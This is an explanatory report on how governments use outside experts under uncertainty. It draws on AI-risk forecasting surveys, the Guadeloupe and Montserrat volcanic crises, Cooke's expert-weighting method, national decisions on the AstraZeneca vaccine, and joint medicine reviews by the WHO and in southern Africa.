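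This doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including some on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Forecasting records so far therefore give a minister little help in choosing between a worried adviser and a calm one.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the first results, experts expected AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

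In April and May 2026, the panel repeated one of its first questions, which asked how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, as well as the public's answers.

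| Mean expected importance of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because superforecasters moved further than experts in the same direction. But the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, which matters because a government needs voters' support as well as its advisers' agreement. Many large individual changes also partly cancelled out in the averages, since 15% of participants went up by more than a point and 11% went down by as much.

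The scale measures importance rather than danger, so this convergence doesn't show that the dispute about catastrophe is ending. In a survey in May and June that was closer to that subject, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters, who had been less worried than the experts in 2022, were slightly more worried about harm of this size.

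The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but not superforecasters'. The experts' median probability for 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Without superforecasters' figures, we can't tell whether the gap between the two groups in the tournament has closed.

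The panel also cannot show what caused the convergence on AI's importance. Between the two surveys, participants could have read evaluations, used better models themselves or followed the news about Claude Mythos. There was no comparison group without that information, so the share of the convergence due to evaluations is unknown.

### Whose word people accept

The adversarial collaboration gives some indication of which evaluators could persuade whom. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would raise their median estimate to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried. The concerned group would lower theirs to 6% if at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. The sceptics would ignore those researchers completely, so the groups would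 be expected to disagree more once they knew whether the researchers had changed their estimates.

If this also holds for governments, a foreign institute may persuade people best by first convincing a local expert they already trust. A Norwegian sceptic might take a sceptical colleague who has spent a few months at AISI more seriously than AISI's own report. But the collaboration compared schools of thought, not nationalities. A foreign evaluator might also seem more neutral to people who distrust both sides at home.

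A survey experiment could test this directly by giving everyone the same finding but attributing it at random to their own country's institute, a foreign one such as AISI or CAISI, or the Network. Researchers would then ask separately about the risk and which policy participants prefer. None of the institute's studies did this. Their participants were forecasters, researchers and members of the public rather than officials with a decision to make, and none set out to test what happens in a country with few specialists.

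Such a country would find it difficult to run the experiment alone. If answers typically vary by 25 percentage points, researchers need about 100 people for each version of the finding to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Three versions would require about 300 people, and a small country has far fewer specialists and responsible officials than that. Several countries could pool their officials, or one country could survey its wider civil service, though its members may trust different people than the few who advise the minister do.

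## Volcanic crises on Guadeloupe and Montserrat: outside scientists on small islands

The Caribbean islands of Guadeloupe and Montserrat have both had to rely on visiting scientists to judge whether a volcano was about to kill people. On Guadeloupe, a French overseas department, more than 70,000 people left their homes in 1976 for fear of a large eruption that never came. On Montserrat, a British territory that had about 12,000 inhabitants, a volcano began erupting in 1995 and eventually drove most of them away.

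### The alarm on Guadeloupe

About 75,000 people lived around Guadeloupe's volcano, La Soufrière. The volcano's observatory had a staff of four and belonged to the Institut de Physique du Globe (IPGP), a research institute in Paris. The institute's former director complained that its observatories had never had enough money and that a crisis was generally the only chance to get more (Jobert, 1976, in *Report on the Means Given at I.P.G.P. for Its Volcanological Mission*).

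The observatory normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. It recorded 296 in the last weeks of 1975 and 2,713 between March and early July 1976, according to Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*. On 8 July the volcano exploded, and ash darkened the sky for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order, though nearly all returned within two weeks.

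Scientists had to decide whether the eruption was phreatic or magmatic. In a phreatic eruption, groundwater flashes into steam and throws out old rock, which is dangerous mainly near the summit. In a magmatic eruption, molten rock reaches the surface and can produce pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash. A pyroclastic flow had killed 29,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902.

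Haroun Tazieff, who headed the IPGP's volcanology service, led a team of six to the island in July at the French government's request. He found no sign of magma, thought a pyroclastic flow extremely unlikely, and expected clear warning signs before any serious worsening. Before leaving for Ecuador on 26 July, he recommended that the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, consult John Tomblin, who ran a seismic research unit in Trinidad.

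On 10 August Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Within days, scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested that new magma was close to the surface. Robert Brousse, the Paris-based head of a government-appointed scientific committee, returned and warned that an eruption could be imminent.

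On 15 August, Brousse, Tomblin and Michel Feuillard, the head of the local observatory, told officials that people had to leave. The prefect ordered 73,600 people to evacuate, though some had already gone. By nine that evening the last 40,000 had left, except for about 2,000 who refused.

The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000. Tomblin's figures six days earlier had implied an 87.5% chance of no large eruption. The evidence had become more alarming, but not enough to justify near-certainty. The French president had also asked in May for a policy of zero risk. Under that policy, a 1% chance of disaster requires the same evacuation as a 50% chance, so only a scientist who could rule one out would have changed the decision.

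### Tazieff against Allègre and Brousse

Tazieff came back on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. An explosion injured him at the summit the following day, but he still said that people could safely return to work during daylight. Claude Allègre, a geochemist who had just become director of the IPGP, disagreed. In mid-September he and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation and that major events were likely within weeks or months.

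The two men were also fighting over an institution. In a letter of 6 September, Allègre (1976) called Tazieff's service skeletal and proposed abolishing it as part of a reorganisation. By the time the IPGP's scientific board dismissed Tazieff as head of its volcano observatories on 27 October, each man's reputation depended on what the volcano did next. Tazieff resigned from the institute.

A full evacuation took three days, so the practical question behind the quarrel was whether the volcano would give at least three days' warning (Beauducel and Besson, 2008, *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*). Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, cited a record of 16 cases at comparable Caribbean volcanoes. Five had produced pyroclastic flows, in at least two cases less than two days after the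 eruption began. By mid-August, though, La Soufrière had been erupting for five weeks, so the precedent was alarming only if a magmatic stage could begin just as suddenly.

A witness to the crisis later wrote in the French journal Global Chance that nobody had seriously debated the quality of the measurements or their interpretation, or how a magmatic eruption would affect different parts of the island. The argument took place largely in the press, and on 11 November Allègre and Tazieff debated each other on national television.

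Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States settled one of the factual disputes. It found no fresh glass in the ash from the July explosion, and in October it confirmed that the ash contained no new magma. The glass reported in August was old material, which geologists later traced to an eruption in about 1530. On 8 October Feuillard, the official who knew the volcano best, changed his advice and agreed that people could return to a large part of the evacuated area. He cited both the lack of new magma and the decline in unrest.

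### The international committee

That same day the prefect asked Paris for an international group of experts. Eight scientists, six of them from outside France, met there from 15 to 18 November under Frank Press, an American geophysicist. One of them, Richard Fiske of the US Geological Survey, was already familiar with the dispute, having installed instruments on the volcano in August and spoken at a press conference in September.

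The evidence had become more reassuring by the time they met. The observatory had recorded 5,989 earthquakes in August but 2,315 in October, instruments had detected no clear swelling of the ground, and the ash contained no new magma. October's earthquake count was still about 150 times the normal rate.

The committee accepted that the explosions could be either purely phreatic or caused by magma that had risen at depth. It endorsed the August evacuation, judged the direct risk low, and recommended that people return. It also asked for better monitoring and better communication between scientists and residents. Brousse and Allègre could accept these conclusions because the committee did not call the evacuation a mistake, and Tazieff could accept the advice to send people home.

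On 18 November the French government announced that every area would be open from 1 December, and the evacuation formally ended on 15 December, four weeks after the committee had finished. The committee deserves only part of the credit. Officials had been reopening districts since September, only about 7,000 people remained in relocation centres, and the leader of the IPGP's own team on the island had declared the crisis over on 17 November. The committee added a judgment from people whom neither side employed, which made it easier for ministers to complete the reopening that local officials had started.

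Many residents of the two towns nearest the volcano were unwilling to go back while ash was still falling. The volcano exploded nine more times between January and March 1977, and some explosions were among the largest of the crisis. Nobody died, which was consistent with the committee's assessment of the risk.

The scientific dispute went on for years. Tazieff summarised his views in *Nature* in 1977 and proposed a code of conduct for volcanologists who advise on evacuations (McBirney, 1998). He was still arguing his case in *What is to be forecast* (Tazieff, 1979). Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues replied with the theory of a "still-born" magmatic eruption, in which heat and gas from a magma chamber about six kilometres down drove the steam explosions but the magma never reached the surface.

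Beauducel and Besson compared the arguments for a purely phreatic eruption with what scientists learned afterwards.

| Argument for a purely phreatic eruption | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| La Soufrière had no violent eruption on record | geologists found deposits from several violent prehistoric ones |
| earthquake swarms in the Caribbean, as on Montserrat, often pass without an eruption | volcanoes erupted on St Vincent in 1979 and on Montserrat from 1995 |
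| the earthquakes did not move towards the surface | a 1979 study found that some swarms did, within hours |
| steam explosions rarely lead to a magmatic eruption | they did at Mount St Helens, Pinatubo, Unzen and Montserrat |

The evidence against magma was that the gas and ash at the surface looked phreatic (steam-driven) and no magma came out. Beauducel and Besson worked for the IPGP, so they were reviewing their own institute's side of the dispute. Still, most later researchers favour some role for magma. Tazieff's forecast was right, but this view makes his reasons weaker than they seemed, because the volcano may have come closer to a magmatic eruption than he thought.

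### Was the evacuation justified?

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out what a reasonable scientist should have believed given the evidence of 1976. Seven volcanologists met for two days in 2007 and estimated, for example, how likely it was that sulphur dioxide would be present at the surface if magma were rising. The researchers put these estimates into a Bayesian network, a model that links causes to their signs and updates the probability of an eruption as observations come in.

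Based on the observations available on 31 August 1976, the network gave a 50% chance of no eruption in the next three months and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption. Hincks and colleagues concluded that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible, but that the evidence did not support the confidence some scientists had expressed.

The 40% warrants caution for several reasons. It takes into account the false report of fresh glass, because scientists believed it at the time. The seven volcanologists admitted they could not forget what they had learned since 1976, and the researchers thought some of their probabilities might be too high. Jean-Christophe Komorowski, who co-wrote the paper, had directed the Guadeloupe observatory, which had an interest in the answer. The network's probability of a magmatic eruption also stayed elevated until the end of November, after the committee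 had judged the risk low and advised people to return.

The decision to evacuate can be defended with a much lower figure. The evacuation cost about $342 million, or 60% of the island's annual output. Suppose a large eruption would have killed one evacuee in ten, or 7,360 people. At Tomblin's probability of 12.5%, the evacuation would have saved 920 lives on average, at about $370,000 each. At 0.1%, which is closer to Tazieff's view, it would have saved seven, at about $46 million each. This dispute was about the probability, and a government that weighed costs could have decided either way depending on whom it believed. But most of the cost came from people staying away for months, which nobody knew would happen on 15 August, so the case for evacuating in August is stronger than the case for keeping everyone out through October.

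Many islanders never accepted that the evacuation was necessary. France already had a policy of moving the banana port from Basse-Terre, the evacuated capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre, and the evacuation sped up Basse-Terre's decline. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that many people still believe scientists exaggerated the risk for political reasons. Most members of the international committee were foreign, but it could do little about that suspicion because it met in Paris and reported to the same government.

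Guadeloupe did gain better monitoring. Boursorama's *Cinquante ans après l'éruption de 1976, la Soufrière de Guadeloupe* reports that the observatory now has about 60 stations on the volcano's dome, and that last November the authorities rehearsed evacuating part of Saint-Claude, a town on its slopes.

### Montserrat

Montserrat's volcano, the Soufrière Hills, had no recorded eruptions when it began to emit steam and ash in July 1995. Fresh magma reached the surface about four months later. In August 1996 the Los Angeles Times, in *Volcanoes : Eruption Roulette*, asked whether Montserrat, like Guadeloupe, was about to go through a long evacuation without a big eruption. On 25 June 1997 pyroclastic flows killed 19 people.

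By 2009 the eruption on Montserrat had killed 21 citizens, forced the evacuation of about 60% of the island and reduced its population from 11,000 to about 4,000 (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*, 2009). The eruption's fifth and last phase of lava growth ended in February 2010 (Wadge, Voight and colleagues, *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*).

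Montserrat was too small to keep its own team of volcanologists, but it already shared one. The Trinidad unit that Tomblin had led is part of the University of the West Indies and monitors earthquakes and volcanoes for the English-speaking islands of the eastern Caribbean. Caribbean Beat's *Fire down below* explains that ten territories, including Montserrat, help pay for it. Its scientists therefore knew the region and worked partly for the islands they advised, unlike the experts from Paris.

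The new Montserrat Volcano Observatory brought Caribbean and British scientists together on the island. Its staff monitored the volcano daily and warned officials when it changed, while a wider panel assessed the longer-term risks. In December 1997 scientists met in Antigua to prepare the first full risk assessment, then continued the work in Britain and at the observatory with help from risk professionals. They wrote two reports, one on what the volcano might do and another, published by the observatory, on the danger this posed to people. Separating them made it easier to see whether a disagreement was about the volcano's behaviour or about who would be exposed to it.

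The Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the assessments as consistent and quantitative over more than 17 years. Forecasts usually covered the next six months, which gave officials time to act and was short enough for the scientists to say something useful.

The governor, whom Britain appoints, and the island's government decided which areas to close, not the scientists. The assessments estimated the risk of death in each area, which officials could compare with other risks when they drew the boundaries. If a pyroclastic flow has a 2% chance of reaching a village in a given year and would kill everyone there, someone who never leaves runs a 2% risk, while a farmer who spends four hours a day there runs about 0.3%. Officials could reasonably ban people from living in the village but let them farm there,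 much as officials on Guadeloupe had let many people enter closed areas only by day. Scientists can estimate both risks, but the highest risk that a government should let people take is a question of values.

### Authority and blame

The people who died in June 1997 were in areas that officials had already closed. Some had gone back to look after crops or animals. An inquest later partly blamed the authorities for some of the deaths because they had provided too little farmland in the safe north. The scientists had warned of the danger, so a better forecast would probably not have saved these people, but safe land to farm might have.

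Islanders depended on the scientists for years, and some residents, particularly expatriates, came to resent them. When a boundary moved, a household could lose its home because of a probability that few people could check. The scientists did not make the decision, but they were easier to find than the officials in London who paid for much of the response. *Science in a crisis* (Mahony, 2025) connects the 1990s with an earthquake crisis on Montserrat in the 1930s, and describes volcanology as a field in which competing imperial interests are unusually visible.

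Visiting scientists can also get in each other's way. In 1999 a committee of the international volcanologists' association issued guidelines, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*, which list common causes of friction. Team members may keep data to themselves or air their disagreements in public, and a newcomer may start on a prime research topic while a colleague is still working to keep people safe. All of these problems can arise when experts are pooled, and a country with few specialists has little power to discipline visiting scientists it cannot replace.

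### Cooke's method

Officials on Guadeloupe had to choose between famous scientists who disagreed. On Montserrat, scientists used a procedure that the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, which combines experts' opinions according to how well each expert judges uncertainty. Cooke's method doesn't require experts to agree, whereas the experiments with forecasters used debate to try to move opponents toward agreement.

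The experts first answer test questions, called seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and they do not. One might be how far a flow travelled in a past eruption. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the expert's low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value.

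The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits this pattern. For each of the four ranges, the organiser takes the share of true answers that fell in it (*s*) and the share that should have (*p*), and calculates *s* × ln(*s*/*p*). The organiser then adds up the four results and multiplies the total by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance, which the organiser looks up in a standard chi-squared table, using three degrees of freedom.

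| True answers out of 10 | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ones. The product determines the expert's weight, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The overconfident expert in this example would get almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

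The organiser then asks the real questions and combines the answers. The full method combines ranges, but single estimates show the effect. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of a large eruption in the next six months.

| Expert | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 0.6 | 3 points |
| Second | 20% | 0.3 | 6 points |
| Third | 60% | 0.1 | 6 points |
| Combined | | 1.0 | 15% |

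With equal weights, the answer would be about 28%. A government that evacuates at 20% would act on the equal-weight figure but not on the weighted one. If the first and third experts swapped weights, the result would be 42.5%. The choice of seed questions can therefore determine whether the government evacuates. A good record on past eruptions also may not carry over to an event that no living expert has seen.

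The main advantage is that everyone can agree to the rules before knowing whom they will favour. The method is also quick. Hincks and colleagues report that on Montserrat in 1995–96 the scientists often completed a round, including the test questions, in about an hour and had the results an hour later. But officials who see only the 15% would not know that one expert had said 60%, so they need the individual answers too.

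The method works less well with very few experts. Hincks and colleagues considered their seven experts close to the minimum, and weighted them equally because the group was small and its members had different specialities. A single small island could not have assembled even seven, which is a practical reason to recruit experts from several countries.

### How well the forecasts did

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For a large eruption on Guadeloupe, Tomblin's 12.5% scores 0.016, the 40% from the later reanalysis scores 0.16, and the prefect's near-certainty, if he meant a large eruption, scores almost 1. Tazieff has the best score of all. But a single outcome can't show who judged best, because even if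 the 40% was well founded, a large eruption was still less likely than not.

Hincks and colleagues' network had a more serious failure. For the start of July 1976, after months of rising earthquake counts, it gave at most about a 7% chance of a phreatic explosion in the next three months, but the first one came within days.

Montserrat is a better place to test such forecasts because the scientists made them repeatedly and could soon compare them with what the volcano did. The first test came on 26 December 1997, eight days after the Antigua group's report covered the danger that the lava dome and the side of the volcano could collapse. The side did collapse, sending a violent pyroclastic flow across land that officials had already evacuated. The scientists had identified the right danger, but one collapse cannot show whether they had given it the right probability.

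## Medicines: one shared assessment, many national decisions

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) pools national experts routinely, whereas the volcanologists on Guadeloupe came together in an emergency. When a company wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union, one group of experts assesses it for all the member states. The European Commission uses their opinion to decide whether the medicine may go on sale. Each country still decides how to use it, and in the spring of 2021 European countries made very different decisions about the same COVID-19 vaccine.

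### How the EMA pools experts

National medicines agencies supply the experts on the EMA's committees, according to its *How the committees work*. The committee that assesses medicines for people has one member from each EU state, so Malta has as many seats as Germany. The EMA's rules also give a seat to each country in the European Economic Area but outside the EU, such as Norway and Iceland. The committee can add up to five specialists in subjects where it lacks expertise.

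For each application, the committee appoints two of its members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, to lead the work. Each has a team of assessors, usually at a national agency. The two teams examine the company's data and write reports, which members from the other countries review before the whole committee adopts a single opinion.

A small country gets thorough assessments of far more medicines than its own staff could examine, and a seat from which it can object to those assessments. In return, it lends the EMA some of its few experts. It can also contribute data, which is how Denmark and Norway most influenced the vaccine dispute.

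### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

On 11 March 2021 Denmark and Norway paused their use of AstraZeneca's vaccine, Vaxzevria. Doctors had reported a rare but severe condition that combined blood clots with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Norwegian doctors were among the first to conclude that the vaccine was the cause, according to Science Norway's *Country should not use AstraZeneca or the Johnson & Johnson vaccines*. Researchers then searched Danish and Norwegian health registers and found more clots in the veins of the brain than expected.

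The EMA's safety committee reached a conclusion within four weeks of the pause. The agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) gives the timetable. A specially convened expert group met online for an afternoon on 29 March, and a report on new data followed on 3 April. Comments were due by noon on Easter Monday, 5 April, and the committee adopted its conclusion on 7 April.

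The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found that the AstraZeneca vaccine might well have caused the clots but that its benefits still outweighed its risks. Most cases had appeared within two weeks of vaccination, mostly in women under 60 (EMA, 2021). This did not establish that younger women ran a higher risk. In Sweden, most recipients under 65 were healthcare workers (Krisinformation.se, *The age limit is still 65 for Astra Zeneca vaccine*, 2021). If most of those workers were women, cases would cluster among younger women even with the same risk for everyone.

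Some governments had already restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine. Germany stopped giving it to people under 60 at the end of March, and a day later the EMA said there was "no evidence" to support such a restriction, according to DW's *EMA* (2021). Reuters' *Some countries limit AstraZeneca vaccine use after possible link to blood clots* (2021) reports that EU health ministers met on 7 April and failed to agree on common guidance. Two days later the Commission asked the EMA to compare the vaccine's benefits and risks by age.

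The EMA published that comparison on 23 April. It estimated that one vaccinated person in 100,000 developed the condition. It compared this risk with the hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent at monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 people. The EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* explains that these were European rates from September 2020, March 2021 and January 2021. The benefits rose with age and the infection rate. But the EMA set no age limit and left national authorities to take account of local infections and vaccine supply.

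EMA's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) describes several gaps in the data. Only some countries had supplied figures by sex, and the low-infection scenario relied on data from nine countries. The estimate of clots depended on people reporting them, so the committee also ran a version that allowed for missed cases. The committee did not consider occupation or existing illness, though a nurse and an office worker of the same age could face very different risks of infection.

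### Different choices from the same assessment

National recommendations that spring ranged from giving the vaccine only to older people to not using it at all.

| Country | Who should receive the AstraZeneca vaccine |
|---|---|
| Denmark | nobody |
| Norway | nobody |
| Sweden | people aged 65 and over |
| Germany | people aged 60 and over |
| France | people aged 55 and over |

Denmark dropped the vaccine in mid-April without disputing the EMA's conclusion. Søren Brostrøm, head of the Danish Health Authority, said the authority was "basically in agreement with EMA's assessment". In the Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021), Brostrøm explained that the epidemic was under control and that Denmark had other vaccines and had come a long way in vaccinating older people. He added that Denmark would have used the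 vaccine without hesitation in a violent third wave.

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose the vaccine prevents 80% of infections for four months, and one recipient in 100,000 develops the clotting condition, which kills 30% of those who have it. The vaccine would then cause 0.3 deaths per 100,000 recipients. At the EMA's lowest infection rate, 55 per 100,000 people a month, it would prevent 55 × 4 × 0.8 = 176 infections. It would therefore save more recipients than it kills only if an infected person's risk of dying exceeds 0.3/176, or about 0.17%. At the highest infection rate, the threshold falls to about 0.011%.

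The supply of other vaccines matters about as much. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health estimated that dropping the AstraZeneca vaccine would delay the programme by about two weeks. For someone who would get a different vaccine after that delay, the AstraZeneca vaccine provides about two weeks of extra protection rather than four months.

Norway had also measured a higher clot risk, of more than 1 in 20,000. Four of its eight recorded cases were fatal, which implies at least 2.5 deaths per 100,000. The table shows how high an infected person's risk of dying must be for the vaccine to save more recipients than it kills.

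| Monthly infections per 100,000 | Four months' protection, EMA's clot rate | Two weeks' protection, EMA's clot rate | Two weeks' protection, Norwegian clot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.17% | 1.4% | 11% |
| 401 | 0.023% | 0.19% | 1.6% |
| 886 | 0.011% | 0.085% | 0.7% |

Only very old or very ill people had an 11% risk of dying if infected, and Norway had vaccinated most of its oldest residents or was about to. With few infections and other vaccines on the way, a government could drop this vaccine without being unusually cautious. The calculation leaves out the infections that vaccinated people would otherwise have passed on, so it understates the benefit to the population.

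Chance is unlikely to explain the Norwegian rate, even though it is based on only eight cases. If the figures are right, no more than 160,000 people had received the vaccine, and at the EMA's rate one or two of them would have developed the condition. At that rate, eight or more cases would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Norwegian doctors may have been better at finding cases, which would mean the EMA's estimate was too low for everyone. Or Norway may have vaccinated more susceptible people, in which case its figure would not apply to older people elsewhere.

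The answer also depended on what was counted. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* (Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues, 2021) modelled the French epidemic from May to September, assuming that other vaccines would be available but would not replace the unused AstraZeneca doses. In this model, limiting the vaccine to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 COVID-19 deaths in that group and cause three deaths from clots. Offering it to all adults would prevent four COVID-19 deaths among people aged 18 to 29 and cause 12 deaths from clots in the same group.

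For people aged 40 to 54, the result depended on assumptions about the epidemic and vaccine deliveries, so France's limit of 55 was roughly the age at which the case for the vaccine stopped depending on them. But at every age, the vaccine prevented more intensive-care admissions than it caused. Offering it to all adults also led to the fewest hospital admissions, 38,100, compared with 42,400 under the age limit and 45,900 if France stopped using it. Young adults would have run an extra risk partly to protect older people. Better clot data would not settle whether a government should ask them to do that, because the question is one of values.

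An Italian study, *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine*, was more favourable to the vaccine. Among people under 60, only those aged 20 to 29 had no clear benefit. For them, the vaccine prevented 0.7 COVID-19 deaths for each death it caused, with an uncertainty range from 0.27 to 2.11. The Italian researchers counted eight months of protection, about twice the period in the French model. The longer period would raise the estimated benefit even if both teams assumed the same risk of clots.

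Sweden's limit of 65 and Germany's of 60 are harder to explain by local conditions alone. Germany's regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021), reported that most cases by then had been in people under 60, which may be why Germany chose that age. A country with plenty of other vaccines also loses little by setting its limit a few years too high.

### Caution and a second opinion in Norway

Differences in caution are easier to see within Norway, where everyone faced the same epidemic. On 15 April the Norwegian Institute of Public Health recommended dropping the vaccine permanently. *A Broader Basis for Making Decisions concerning Viral Vector Vaccines* (Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services, 2021) records that the health minister, Bent Høie, called the institute's assessment "solid and thorough" but refused to make a final decision. The institute had compared deaths from the vaccine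 with deaths from COVID-19. Høie also wanted to consider the effects of a slower programme, which he worried would prolong restrictions for children and adolescents.

The government appointed a committee of 13 to reassess AstraZeneca's vaccine and a similar one from Janssen. Two members came from abroad: Marie-Paule Kieny from a French research institute and John Edmunds from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. On 10 May the committee advised against using either vaccine in the national programme. Four members would have let anyone choose to have either vaccine, while the majority would have allowed this only in special circumstances, such as a trip to see sick relatives in a country with many infections.

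The government then dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine and ruled out even voluntary use. For Janssen's, however, it supported the minority's view that people should judge the risk for themselves. Because Høie made statements both before and after the committee reported, his change of position is better documented than most, and the committee may well have persuaded him. But he also cited larger expected deliveries of other vaccines and a longer interval between doses, which would let more people be vaccinated sooner. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services' *The AstraZeneca vaccine will be removed from the COVID-19 vaccination programme* (2021), these changes had reduced the disadvantages of refusal since April. It is also unclear from the government's account what the two foreign members added.

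Countries also disagreed about what to do for people who had already had one dose. The EMA recommended a second dose of the same vaccine after 4 to 12 weeks, because it had little or no data on switching. The Norwegian and Icelandic members of its committee recorded their agreement. Yet Norway's public health institute had already promised these people a different vaccine, as had Denmark, and Sweden did the same for those under 65. Neither the EMA nor the Nordic authorities knew how the risk of clots after a second dose compared with the risk after the first. Given this uncertainty, the EMA kept to the schedule it had approved, while the Nordic authorities avoided a vaccine with a known danger.

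In April the EMA found a possible link between the vaccine and the clots, but national policies did not converge, and more countries restricted the vaccine afterwards. By then countries mostly disagreed about what to do, and much less about whether the danger was real. A common policy might have served them worse, since a dose did more good in a country with many infections and few alternatives. Norway lent doses to Sweden and Iceland while its own programme was on hold.

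### Borrowed assessments and joint reviews

Many countries do not belong to a union with a shared medicines agency, but they can still rely on assessments from elsewhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a prequalification programme, in which it assesses a medicine and inspects the factory. Under the WHO's collaborative registration procedure, a national regulator can accept that work instead of repeating it.

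The manufacturer has to ask for this because the WHO's reports contain confidential details of its product. The company sends the national regulator the same file that it gave the WHO, apart from minor local changes. The regulator then receives the WHO's reports and promises a decision within 90 days. It has another 30 days to tell the WHO and the company its decision, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*.

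Companies are more willing to show regulators confidential information because sharing it requires their consent. But this also lets companies choose which countries benefit. A regulator cannot use another regulator's report on a medicine that nobody has applied to sell in its country. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* compared six countries in southern Africa and found that some had received no applications for new active substances in two years. Outside scientists also cannot check the confidential reports. This problem has caused more open conflict over pesticides, where companies withheld safety studies.

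Between 2013 and 2018, the procedure led to 403 registrations in a group that had grown to 36 countries and the 15-member Caribbean Community. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* takes these figures from the Gates Foundation, where two of the paper's authors worked. The figures show that regulators used the procedure, but some of those medicines would have reached the same countries later without it.

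A similar procedure for diagnostic tests began in 2019. It requires the product to keep the same name, product codes, factory and labelling as the version the WHO assessed. In *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*, manufacturers of HIV tests complained that this is difficult when countries have different labelling laws. They have a commercial interest in looser rules, but a regulator can indeed rely on a foreign assessment only if its own market gets the same product.

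In October 2013, the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia met in Windhoek and began reviewing applications together, with help from the WHO. All four had large backlogs, struggled to keep staff, and lacked the skills to assess some types of product. They named the scheme ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. According to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, they wanted to reduce their workload, approve medicines faster, train staff, and learn to trust one another's work. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part, though not all actively.

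By December 2021 ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications, with a median time to a recommendation of 12 months, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*. That was slightly longer than ZaZiBoNa's target of 330 days, but much shorter than the times some participating countries reported for their own procedures.

The best-documented comparison is with South Africa, but it is biased toward the joint scheme. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* found that South Africa's median approval time for new active substances was more than four years, almost five times the 330-day target. That figure is for new medicines, while ZaZiBoNa reviewed mostly generics, which are usually easier to assess. Companies also chose which applications to send to ZaZiBoNa and may have picked their best-prepared ones. A fair test would compare similar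 medicines, ideally assigned to each route at random.

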